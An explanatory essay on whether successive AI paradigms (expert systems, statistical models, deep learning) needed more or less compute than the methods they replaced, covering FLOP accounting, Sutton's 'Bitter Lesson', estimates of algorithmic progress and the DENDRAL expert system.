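# Whether successful new AI paradigms used more or less compute than the methods they replaced

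## What is an AI paradigm, and what counts as its compute?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do tasks that people need intelligence for, such as diagnosing an illness or understanding speech. Since the 1950s, researchers have changed their basic method at least twice, first from programs with hand-written rules to statistical models fitted to data, and then to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The computing power used by the leading systems grew enormously over the same period.

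The changes of method may not have caused that growth. A new method may succeed because it can use more compute than the old one could, or because it needs less compute for the same result. In the second case, its users then use the compute they saved, and much more, to improve the method.

### Three paradigms

The word "paradigm" comes from Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay that applies Kuhn's account to AI, uses the word for the theories and methods that a research community accepts as its guide. A narrower definition works better for counting computing power, with a paradigm being a family of methods that share one basic way of producing intelligent behaviour. The essay lists four paradigms since the 1960s, the last of which covers pre-trained models such as GPT, the model behind ChatGPT. Under the narrower definition,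 GPT belongs to deep learning because it is still a many-layered network fitted to data, which leaves three paradigms.

The symbolic paradigm had its heyday between the mid-1960s and the late 1980s, in the form of expert systems. A knowledge engineer questioned specialists and wrote down what they knew, usually as IF/THEN rules. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, selected the rules that fitted each case. Mycin, which diagnosed blood diseases, worked this way. A typical medical rule might link unusual pallor to excess bilirubin. The program stores the symptom in a short-term memory, finds the rule and proposes excess bilirubin as a possible cause. Such a program doesn't learn from its cases, so a person has to edit the rules when medical knowledge changes.

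The statistical paradigm gained ground in the late 1980s and 1990s. People still choose the form of the model and its features, the measured properties that go into it, but an algorithm sets the model's numbers by reducing its prediction error on examples. Speech recognisers built on hidden Markov models work this way. A hidden Markov model treats an utterance as a chain of unseen states, roughly pieces of speech sounds, each of which produces certain measurable sounds with certain probabilities. Training estimates those probabilities from recordings, so linguists don't have to write a rule for each sound. To transcribe new speech, the recogniser searches for the words most likely to have produced the audio.

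Deep learning takes over much of that remaining work. Its networks accept raw pixels, sound or text, and their successive layers learn the features. In a vision network, early layers tend to respond to lines and colours, and later ones to windows or street signs. The usual example is AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a landmark because it was large, ran on graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many simple operations at once), and clearly beat earlier techniques on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs.

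### Counting the operations

"Compute" here means the number of arithmetic operations a system uses. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. (FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of FLOP a chip performs per second.) The main public record of these counts is a database of more than 3,500 models kept by Epoch AI, a research institute. According to *Estimation*, its guide to its methods, Epoch AI counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP, and for older programs that worked in whole numbers it records integer operations instead.

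Training compute covers the operations that fit a model to data before anyone uses it. For an ordinary network the guide offers a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × connections × training examples × passes over the data

The six is roughly the number of operations per connection needed to train on one example. Running the example forward through the network takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to find out how each connection should change takes about four more.

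One example is the original Transformer, the 2017 translation network whose design underlies today's language models. Counting layer by layer, Epoch AI estimates that running one token (a word or piece of a word) forward through the network takes about 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP. Training took 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens. Multiplying the FLOP per token by the number of tokens, and then by three to include the backward pass, gives a total of about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

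Inference compute is what the finished system uses each time it handles an input. For the Transformer, this is only the forward pass, at 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token, so the whole training run used about as much compute as processing 22 billion tokens with the finished network. A laboratory with few users will never process that many tokens, but a company with a popular product can. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development.

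Besides the training run that produces the released model, developers use compute to test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3% over roughly the following year. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of actual operations is probably somewhat lower than their share of spending. Even so, a figure for the training compute of a modern model leaves out a lot of the computing that went into developing it.

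The figures are also rough. When a developer does not publish enough detail to count operations, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and a guess at how much of that speed the run achieved, typically 30% to 50% for large runs. Epoch's confidence labels correspond to errors of up to a factor of 3 for the best entries, 10 for the middle ones and about 30 for the speculative ones. Estimation error could therefore explain a twofold gap between two systems from different decades, but is unlikely to explain a thousandfold gap.

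This accounting doesn't suit rule-based programs well. Nobody fits Mycin to data, so its training compute is close to zero, and all its operations count as inference, when the program works through its rules. Building it took expert time instead. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* describes collaborations between experts and knowledge engineers that could take years or even decades, and rules that made sense individually but misfired when combined with many others. Dividing the training compute of a learned system by that of a rule-based one gives a huge but uninformative ratio, because the count leaves out the human work that the computer took over. Later paradigms still need some human labour to choose features and label examples.

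A program with little or no training can still use a lot of compute when it runs. The chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search during play and hardly any learning, so almost all its compute was inference compute. Comparing only training compute would leave out nearly everything it used.

### Sutton's claim

The best-known view of how compute and paradigms relate comes from Rich Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to exploit more computing power are "ultimately the most effective", and that the gap is wide.

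Sutton's argument starts from the cost of an operation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. A research project lasts only a few years, so the available compute looks fixed, and building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to do better. This works in the short run. As compute grows, methods built on human knowledge level off, partly because the added knowledge makes them complicated and hard to enlarge, while simpler methods keep improving. Sutton names search, which tries out possibilities, and learning as two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

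"The Bitter Lesson" makes two claims without separating them. The first is that winning methods use more compute than the methods they beat. Sutton writes that the early statistical speech recognisers did much more computation than their knowledge-based rivals, and that deep learning uses still more. The second is that winning methods make better use of extra compute, so their results keep improving as compute increases.

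A new method can make better use of extra compute than an old one, whether it needs more or less compute to match the old one's performance. Suppose an old method makes errors on 20% of inputs with one unit of compute and barely improves with more. If a new method needs ten units to reach 20% and a hundred to reach 10%, it will outperform the old method only once people can use more than ten units. If it instead reaches 20% with a tenth of a unit and 10% with ten units, it needs less compute than the old method from the start. In both cases, the leading systems end up using far more compute than the old method did, because the extra compute reduces errors. Someone who sees only the leading systems can't tell which case occurred, and the two have quite different implications for how much compute a future paradigm might need.

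The essay offers little evidence for either claim. It contains no operation counts, and all four of its examples are fields in which the compute-heavy approach won. The thesis is also hard to refute because "ultimately" sets no date, so a knowledge-based method that is ahead today may just not have been overtaken yet. It is also unclear what counts as built-in knowledge. Sutton grants that vision networks keep the notion of convolution, a human design choice that makes a network look for the same pattern everywhere in an image. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that human ingenuity had moved into such choices rather than gone away. These problems don't show that Sutton is wrong, but they do mean that his thesis needs checking case by case, with numbers where they exist.

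### The long-run trend

Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 milestone machine-learning systems published between 1952 and 2022. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, close to the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. After that, it doubled about every six months. Over ten years, the slower rate multiplies compute by 64 and the faster one by about a million. They also see a separate group of very large models from late 2015, beginning with the Go program AlphaGo. These models started at 100 to 1,000 times the compute of the rest, and their compute grew more slowly.

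*Trends in AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models, those near the top in compute when released, has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020. The 90% interval is 4 to 6.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All milestone systems (19) | 21.3 months | about 1.5× | Sevilla and colleagues |
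| 2010–2022 | Regular-scale systems (72) | 5.7 months | about 4.3× | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Late 2015–2022 | Very large systems (16) | 9.9 months | about 2.3× | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Since 2020 | Frontier language models | 5.2 months | about 5× | Epoch AI |

The bend around 2010 coincides with the rise of deep learning, but the data do not establish that it happened because the new paradigm needed more compute.

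The series does not cover the change from hand-written rules to statistics, because Sevilla and colleagues included only systems with an explicit learning component. This excludes Mycin and similar systems. The series has only 19 systems from before 2010, about one for every three years. It counts only the compute used in the final training run because, as Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) explains, researchers seldom report the rest.

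The timing also ties deep learning only loosely to the faster growth in compute. Sevilla and colleagues found a steeper slope but no noticeable jump when deep learning took over, though one might expect a jump if it had simply needed far more compute to get going. Their results hardly change whether deep learning begins in 2010 or in 2012. Several of its ingredients are older than the change in slope. Researchers were training neural networks on GPUs by 2006, and by 2008 others had done the same with support-vector machines, a standard statistical method. Cheap parallel hardware was available to both paradigms, and it may have made deep learning practical at least as much as deep learning created the demand for it.

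Much of the growth in compute happened without a change of paradigm. The Epoch AI figures imply that the compute used to train the top language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, and all of these models are deep networks. Epoch AI attributes the rise to more chips, longer training and better processors. Most of it came from higher spending. Training costs have risen about 3.5 times a year, and the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has improved about 1.5 times a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates roughly account for the fivefold annual growth in compute. Budgets may well have grown because deep learning improves with extra compute, which would support Sutton's claim about scaling. They may also have grown because large companies entered the field, which is how Sevilla and colleagues explain the very large models from 2015 onward.

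A further possibility is that researchers before 2018 used much less compute than they could have. Epoch AI raised this in a 2024 update, after finding that compute growth among the largest models had slowed to about fourfold a year from around 2018. On this account, early deep learning experiments were small for the hardware of the time, and compute rose quickly until further growth required large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI said it was not confident in this explanation.

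The main problem with the trend is that it doesn't account for performance. It shows how much compute the leading systems used, but not how much the older method would have needed to do equally well. Estimating that requires a measure such as the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one at a given level of performance.

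## How can compute needs be compared across paradigms when the tasks change?

There are three sensible ways to compare the compute of an old method with that of a new one, and they can give opposite answers. Same-result compute is the amount each method needs to reach a performance level that the old method had already reached. Compute at adoption is the amount the new system used when it replaced the old method, compared with the amount used by the best old system at that time. Later frontier compute is the amount the new paradigm's leading systems use some years afterwards.

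Suppose the best old speech recogniser gets 20% of words wrong and took 100 units of compute to train. A new method can match it with 10 units, but its inventors use 300, bring the error rate down to 12%, and the field switches. Ten years later, the leading systems built with the new method use a million units and get 4% of words wrong. The new method needs a tenth of the old one's compute for the same result, yet it used three times as much at adoption and 10,000 times as much a decade later. Claims that it needs less compute and that it needs more may both be right, depending on which of these comparisons they refer to.

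The compute needed to reach a fixed result can fall while frontier training compute rises. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented popular image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) cites an estimate that AI training compute doubled about every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, which works out to a roughly 200,000-fold rise in five years. Sevilla and colleagues found a slower rate, one doubling in about six months, which still gives a thousandfold rise over five years. These changes all happened within deep learning, so they don't settle whether AlexNet itself needed more compute than the methods it beat.

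The compute needed to reach the same result is the closest measure of what a method needs, because it holds performance fixed. Compute at adoption also reflects how much hardware the inventors happened to have, and later frontier compute reflects what companies chose to spend. Compute at adoption still helps us judge whether a group with an ordinary budget could have made the breakthrough, and later frontier compute helps us estimate how many chips and power stations the field ends up using.

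Comparing how much compute two methods need for the same result requires a result that both can produce. Mycin and GPT, for example, have no score in common. Speech recognition, translation and image classification are better cases because researchers have applied several generations of methods to each task.

### The compute-equivalent gain

When two methods perform the same task, researchers compare the compute they need for the same result using the compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines this gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the performance that the old method reaches with compute C. A gain of 10 means the new method needs a tenth of the compute, and a gain below 1 means it needs more than the old one.

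Writing the gain as a function matters because the gain can change with scale. For example, an old method might have an error rate of C^−0.10 and a new one 1.5 × C^−0.15, where C is compute in arbitrary units. The scaling exponents, 0.10 and 0.15, set how fast errors fall as compute grows. The factor of 1.5 gives the new method a higher error rate when compute is low, but its errors fall faster as compute grows.

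The two error rates are equal when C^0.05 = 1.5, which gives C = 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. This is the crossover point. To find the gain, set the new method's error at compute C/f equal to the old method's error at compute C:

1.5 × (C/f)^−0.15 = C^−0.10

Solving for f gives f(C) = C^(1/3) / 1.5^(20/3), or about C^(1/3) / 14.9.

| Compute of the old method | Its error rate | Compute the new method needs to match it | Gain |
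|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | about 1,490 | 0.67 |
| 1 million | 25% | about 149,000 | 6.7 |
| 1 billion | 13% | about 14.9 million | 67 |

A researcher with 1,000 units of compute would be right to reject the new method, while one with a billion would find the old method far too wasteful. So whether the new method needs more compute may depend on the level of performance being compared. The crossover also makes good methods hard to spot early. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, an advantage nobody would discover without doing the large runs.

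### Three ways the measure fails

In the example, the gain rises from 6.7 to 67 as the old method's budget grows from a million units to a billion, even though neither method has improved. A historian who measured each year's systems against the old method would record this as steady algorithmic progress.

The gain therefore depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which run only part of the network for each input. Measured against LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before transformers, the gain grows by about 63% a year. Measured against ordinary transformers, the gain for the same models stays at a factor of 2, so rapid progress against an obsolete baseline need not mean any progress over the methods people now use.

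If the old method's error rate levels off at 10%, no amount of compute will bring it to 5%, so the gain at that level is infinite or undefined. Expert systems are a likely example, since a faster computer works through the same rules sooner without adding any. The new method may still need an enormous amount of compute to reach 5%, which the ratio doesn't show.

Comparing compute only at performance levels the old method had already reached avoids the problem of changing tasks, but ignores whatever the new method can do for the first time. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown argued that new capabilities might represent 100-fold or greater gains in efficiency, and that progress on image classification probably understated progress on the abilities people care about.

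The choice of test can also favour the newer paradigm, because people tend to write new tests for what the newest systems do well. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge expects that Llama 2, an older language model, would beat the newer Qwen3 on knowledge of obscure forum posts from 2008 or the history of internet spam. Nobody tests for these things, and Millidge thinks nobody should. He didn't run the comparison. Both models are also transformers, and the bias is likely to be worse between paradigms. For instance, a rule-based program can list the rules behind its diagnosis, but a test of accuracy doesn't measure that.

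Using a test that predates the change reduces this bias, but an old test stops showing differences between systems once most of them score close to 100%. A very hard new test can also hide differences, because weaker systems all score close to 0%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

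### What researchers have measured

The best-known estimate of algorithmic gains is a factor of 22,000 for language models, from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They gathered about 230 neural language models with a known size, amount of training data and score at predicting the next word in standard texts. Their starting point was a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the prediction error, N the number of connections in the network, D the amount of training text, and E the error that no model can avoid. The other letters are constants to fit. Ho and colleagues assumed that each year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors, which they estimated from the data. The compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

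Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023 gives the factor of 22,000 (later papers often date it from 2012). Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and never directly observed a gain as large as 10,000. They estimate that physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so scaling contributed more than better methods did.

Experiments at small scale found more modest gains. Gundlach and colleagues took a small transformer, swapped its components for older versions one at a time, and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most swaps increased the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs, predicted a 21.7-fold total gain, but the complete modern network was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Including published estimates for improvements they couldn't test still left the total gain below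 100-fold.

They then trained networks of different sizes and projected the results to the budgets of 2023. The total rose to about 3,360, most of it from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over recurrent networks grew with scale. This brings the two studies within a factor of 7 of each other, but I wouldn't read much into the agreement. The projection extends to budgets tens of thousands of times larger than those in the experiments. Changing the gap between the two scaling exponents by 25% gives totals from 485 to 35,860, or from 17 to about 2 million if the curves are not anchored to the measured results.

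Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is harsher in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), where he concludes that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the method Ho and colleagues used. He imagines a world that switches to transformers in 2018 and then only makes them bigger. If their advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold by 2025, the method would show a further tenfold algorithmic improvement even though no algorithm had changed since the switch. He guesses that, beyond the transformer itself, better learning algorithms have contributed perhaps a factor of 10 since 2018.

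Byrnes also disputes a claim by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that algorithmic progress multiplies efficiency by about 4 each year. He suspects that this figure involves double counting. When a company buys more chips, its software may keep them less busy until engineers restore the old utilisation. Counting that fix as algorithmic progress and the chips as extra compute would count the same gain twice. This is an informed guess about what Amodei meant, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model. His criticism of the halving time is stronger, but it rests entirely on the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

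Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Testing how well a model predicts the next word misses much of what developers now do to it after its initial training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests of reasoning, coding and other skills into a single capability number for each model. Few models took all the tests, so the paper uses models that took the same two tests to work out which test is harder. This places models that took only one of them on the same scale.

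To convert capability into compute, the paper uses three families of Llama models, each trained in several sizes with the same recipe. In these families, capability rises by about 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. At the frontier, better methods added about 0.297 a year at fixed compute. Dividing the second number by the first and taking the exponential shows that a year of better methods was equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of about 6. This estimate depends heavily on those few Llama models, and the plausible range is 1 to 50. The calculation also assumes that gains are the same at every scale, which the experiments above give reason to doubt.

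The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published a still higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper estimates how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls. For each score on a combined index of tests, it finds the lowest training compute that any model had used to reach that score and tracks how this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The required compute fell by a factor of 60 a year using a weighted average of the trends, and by 16 using the median. The paper's overall estimate is 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

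One reader objected that inefficient large models drove the result. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 reportedly used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the next model at the same level would look like a huge advance. This can happen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and reached the same score band with far less compute, and nobody thinks the field's algorithms improved that much in a week. But removing the two models only lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16, and the reader withdrew the claim. The remaining objection was that the estimates were unreliable, because the rates for individual score levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000 a year.

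Measures of catch-up progress also leave out some of the compute involved. A small model can learn from the output of a large one, and its training compute then excludes the compute used for the large model. The follower does need less compute, but it couldn't have built the model first with so little.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Next-word prediction, 2012–2023 | about 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) |
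| Gundlach and colleagues | Next-word prediction, projected and measured against LSTMs | about 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined tests, models at the capability frontier | about 6× (1–50×) |
| MIRI | Combined tests, catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

Rates for image classification are near the bottom of this range. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates that compute requirements halved every nine months, which is a reduction of about 2.5× a year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the halving time from Hernandez and Brown's experiments at 16 months.

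None of these studies compares deep learning with the statistical or symbolic methods before it. Linking tests together can't provide that comparison, because it requires systems that have been run on both the older and the newer tests, and nobody has run Mycin on the exams used to evaluate language models. Evidence about changes of paradigm therefore has to come from individual tasks on which both methods competed.

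### Other yardsticks

Counting operations allows comparison across decades because an addition in 1975 is the same as an addition in 2025, but the result depends on which operations are counted. For example, Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought gains equivalent to a tenfold increase in initial training compute. But each answer takes substantially more compute to produce, so these models may look efficient by training compute and inefficient by inference compute.

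Measuring compute in dollars instead of operations can reverse the comparison when the two systems come from different years. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) attributes falling training costs both to cheaper compute and to algorithms that need less of it. If a dollar buys 30% more operations each year, it buys about 14 times as many after a decade. A new method could then use ten times as many operations as one from a decade earlier and still cost less.

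Byrnes gives an example that involves both effects. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Nanochat, a recent small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, costs about $73, or roughly 600 times less. Byrnes roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to software that uses the chips more fully, and 8 to better data. Cheaper hardware and fuller use of it don't change the number of operations, so his figures imply that nanochat needs about 40 times fewer operations.

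When two methods compete in the same year, cheaper operations lower the cost of both. Comparing them by cost therefore gives a different result from comparing them by operation count mainly when one method runs better on cheap hardware, as neural networks do on GPUs, or needs more human work, as expert systems did. Modern systems have labour costs too. Millidge puts the annual revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that prepare training data, at around $1 billion each, mostly from large AI laboratories as far as he can tell.

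When two methods run on the same chips, the one that performs more operations usually uses more energy. But a method that moves less data can use less energy for the same number of operations, because moving numbers in and out of memory also takes energy. Gundlach and colleagues note that FlashAttention, a way of organising one of the transformer's main calculations, saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOP. Energy comparisons across decades also reflect differences between chips, since newer processors use less energy per operation.

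The share of available hardware a method used is the best measure of how demanding it felt to the people who adopted it. Before 2010, training compute grew at about the same pace as hardware, so a system that used ten times the compute of one from six years earlier would have taken up about the same share of a typical laboratory's machines. After 2010, training compute grew faster than hardware, so the leading systems also took a growing share of the world's hardware.

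## Has compute replaced hand-coded human knowledge?

In the 1960s and 1970s, AI researchers added human expertise to programs that searched through huge numbers of possible answers. This improved the programs by letting them skip most of the search, so they had less to compute. Later statistical and deep learning systems used compute to replace much of what experts had written by hand. These systems still require a lot of human work, though of a different kind.

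### How rules cut the search

Much early AI research looked for one method that would work on every problem. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993) describes two that looked promising in the mid-1960s. The General Problem Solver searched for a series of moves from a starting point to a goal, and resolution was a uniform procedure for proving theorems in formal logic.

Programs like these try many combinations of steps, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the solution. Researchers call this combinatorial explosion. With 10 options at each step, there are a million ways to take 6 steps and a trillion ways to take 12, so a computer ten times as fast can look only one step further in the same time.

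DENDRAL, one of the first expert systems, ran into it in chemistry. Researchers at Stanford began the project in 1965 to work out how the atoms in an unknown molecule fit together. Their main evidence came from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into fragments and records the fragments' masses. One part of the program listed every structure the atoms could form. Another predicted the fragments each structure would produce, so that they could be compared with the real ones.

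The list of possible structures quickly became unmanageable as molecules grew. *On Generality and Problem Solving*, by the program's developers Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, gives 989 possible structures for an alcohol or ether with 10 carbon atoms and 11,428,365 for one with 20. Each extra carbon atom multiplies the count by about 2.5, so a computer 1,000 times as fast could handle only seven or eight more carbon atoms.

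The developers first tried to discard bad structures early by running the prediction program on half-built molecules. This failed because each prediction took too long. The predictions also worked best at the ends of a molecule, while the program built outward from the middle. They then added chemists' rules for reading the measurements before the search began. For example, if a spectrum has strong peaks at masses 43, 71 and 86 and any peak at 58, the molecule probably contains a group of atoms called an n-propyl ketone. The program can treat that group as a single block, leaving fewer pieces to arrange.

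They also added rules for a second instrument, the nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer, which can show how many methyl groups (a carbon atom with three hydrogens) a molecule contains. The table gives some of the results Feigenbaum and colleagues reported.

| Molecule | Carbon atoms | Possible structures | Left after mass-spectrum rules | Left after adding NMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-decyl alcohol | 10 | 989 | 211 | 1 |
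| 2-butyl-1-octyl alcohol | 12 | 6,045 | 1,238 | 25 |
| n-tetradecyl alcohol | 14 | 38,322 | 7,639 | 1 |
| Di-n-decyl ether | 20 | 11,428,365 | 22,366 | 1 |
| N,N-dimethyl-n-octadecyl amine | 20 | 14,715,813 | 1,284,792 | 1 |

The program used specialised methods to solve problems about amines, a family of nitrogen compounds, in about half a second each on average. Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that these methods ran up to 30,000 times faster than the most general methods in DENDRAL. At that ratio, the general methods would take more than four hours to solve a half-second problem. The methods with more human knowledge therefore needed far less compute for the same result.

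The figure of 30,000 is the developers' own upper estimate. The rules also account for only part of the saving, much of which came from the second instrument. For straight-chain alcohols, the mass-spectrum rules alone cut the number of candidates only about fivefold, whether the molecule had 10, 12 or 14 carbon atoms, so the number left still grew exponentially with the size of the molecule.

Even so, expert systems are a case of AI advancing with less compute per problem. The approach spread, and Mycin's designers borrowed DENDRAL's way of writing rules. But general search and expert systems are both symbolic methods, so this was a change within a paradigm. It also happened when computers were so weak that researchers had little alternative. Joshua Lederberg, one of DENDRAL's founders, wanted to identify chemicals on Mars, but engineers froze the design of the Viking mission by 1970, before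 any computer fit for space flight could run the program.

### The labour behind the rules

DENDRAL saved compute, but encoding its knowledge of chemistry took thousands of hours of human work, according to Lindsay and colleagues. Bruce Buchanan, one of the developers, worked almost daily with a chemist, Alan Duffield, to draw out rules that specialists used but had never fully written down.

DENDRAL needed separate rules for each family of molecules. The rules for ketones and ethers extended poorly to amines, because nitrogen forms three bonds where oxygen forms two and so allows many more structures. The team had to design a new set of 31 building blocks for amines. In most of chemistry, where it had no special rules, DENDRAL performed no better than a novice.

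Even one field can require an enormous amount of knowledge. Lindsay and colleagues cite an estimate that a chess expert recognises between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns of pieces. If writing down each pattern took an hour, one person would need 5 to 50 years of full-time work to record them all. Faster computers don't relieve this knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, because the slow part is getting knowledge out of people.

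Other problems besides labour held DENDRAL back. Stanford licensed it to a software company after more than 15 years of academic work, but few laboratories used the whole system. Lindsay and colleagues suggest that chemists hadn't heard of it, found it too expensive or didn't want to spend time learning it. It was also useful only for a narrow range of problems. Chemists could often solve the easy ones themselves, and on the hardest ones the program left too many candidates to check.

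The developers of DENDRAL, a leading expert system, were already trying to have computers write some of its rules. Feigenbaum and colleagues argued that once a designer had chosen which part of chemical theory to use, a program should generate the rules. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, took over some of the experts' work by learning rules from molecules whose structures and spectra chemists already knew.

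### When compute becomes cheaper than experts

The choice between writing rules and learning from data is partly a matter of cost. In its simplest form, a system costs:

total cost = wage × hours of labour + price of compute × amount of compute

Suppose a rule-based system takes 10,000 hours of labour and one unit of compute, and a learned system reaches the same accuracy with 1,000 hours and 1,000 units. Labour stays at $60 an hour, while a unit of compute starts at $5,000 and halves in price every two years.

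| Year | Price of a unit of compute | Cost of rule-based system | Cost of learned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5,000 | $605,000 | $5,060,000 |
| 6 | $625 | about $601,000 | $685,000 |
| 8 | $312.50 | about $600,000 | about $373,000 |
| 20 | about $5 | about $600,000 | about $65,000 |

The learned system becomes the cheaper one between years 6 and 8, although neither method has improved and the learned one still uses 1,000 times as much compute. Falling prices alone can therefore produce the pattern Sutton describes.

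In year 20, labour makes up more than 90% of the learned system's cost, so its developers have a strong reason to automate the remaining human work. Deep learning automated the choice of features. According to *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, people previously had to describe a medical scan in terms such as "inflammation" or "large spots on the liver" before a program could use it.

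Recent prices fit the assumption behind the example. Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on four leading AI laboratories from 2014 to 2024 and found that the price of compute fell dramatically relative to the laboratories' wages (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*).

Whether rules are worth writing also depends on how often they are used, because developers pay for rules once but for compute on every run. Suppose chemists spent 5,000 hours writing DENDRAL's rules, and the rules saved four hours of computer time on each problem. If an hour of computer time cost as much as an hour of a chemist's time, the rules would pay for themselves after 1,250 problems. If computer time became a hundred times cheaper, they would pay for themselves after 125,000.

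Cheap compute doesn't make every knowledge-free method practical, however. Each extra carbon atom multiplies the number of structures by 2.5, so halving the price of compute isn't enough to search molecules one atom larger on the same budget. Blind search would still have failed on large molecules after decades of falling prices. Cheap compute could replace rule-writing mainly because statistical methods could learn from examples, which also required data. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* links the rise of machine learning to better databases, the internet and a growing supply of recorded observations. In a field with few records, the learned system in the table might never have reached the required accuracy, whatever the price of compute.

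### Where the human work went

A week after Sutton's essay appeared, Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* that learned systems had only moved the human work elsewhere. His main example is convolution, the one piece of human design that Sutton acknowledges in vision networks. Brooks argues that a network would need many orders of magnitude more compute if it had to learn that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. He gives no measurement, but his argument is the same as the one for DENDRAL's rules, that building in human knowledge saves compute.

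He makes a similar point about labels. One network for self-driving cars misclassified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Developers could correct the network by collecting and labelling enough examples, but Brooks counts this as building in knowledge just as much as programming the network to handle colour properly. He also points to the work of designing each network, choosing how to train it and building special chips to run it. He concludes that researchers should compare everything that solutions require, including human ingenuity and energy.

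Brooks is right that the human work didn't disappear, but he treats all of it as equivalent. DENDRAL's developers had to write new rules for each chemical family, whereas people can reuse a convolutional design to recognise cats, tumours or street signs. Sutton draws roughly this distinction when he says researchers should build in methods for discovering things and leave out the discoveries themselves. One general design can serve many tasks, so the expert work per task can fall even if the total doesn't. Labels are harder to reuse because a new task often needs new ones.

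Games offer the best evidence that a system can sometimes also learn without labels. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without using human openings or strategy, and surpassed earlier systems built on human expertise. This worked because the rules of a game let a computer produce unlimited examples and determine who won. Few real tasks have results that can be checked so easily and reliably. People still had to design AlphaZero's network and training method.

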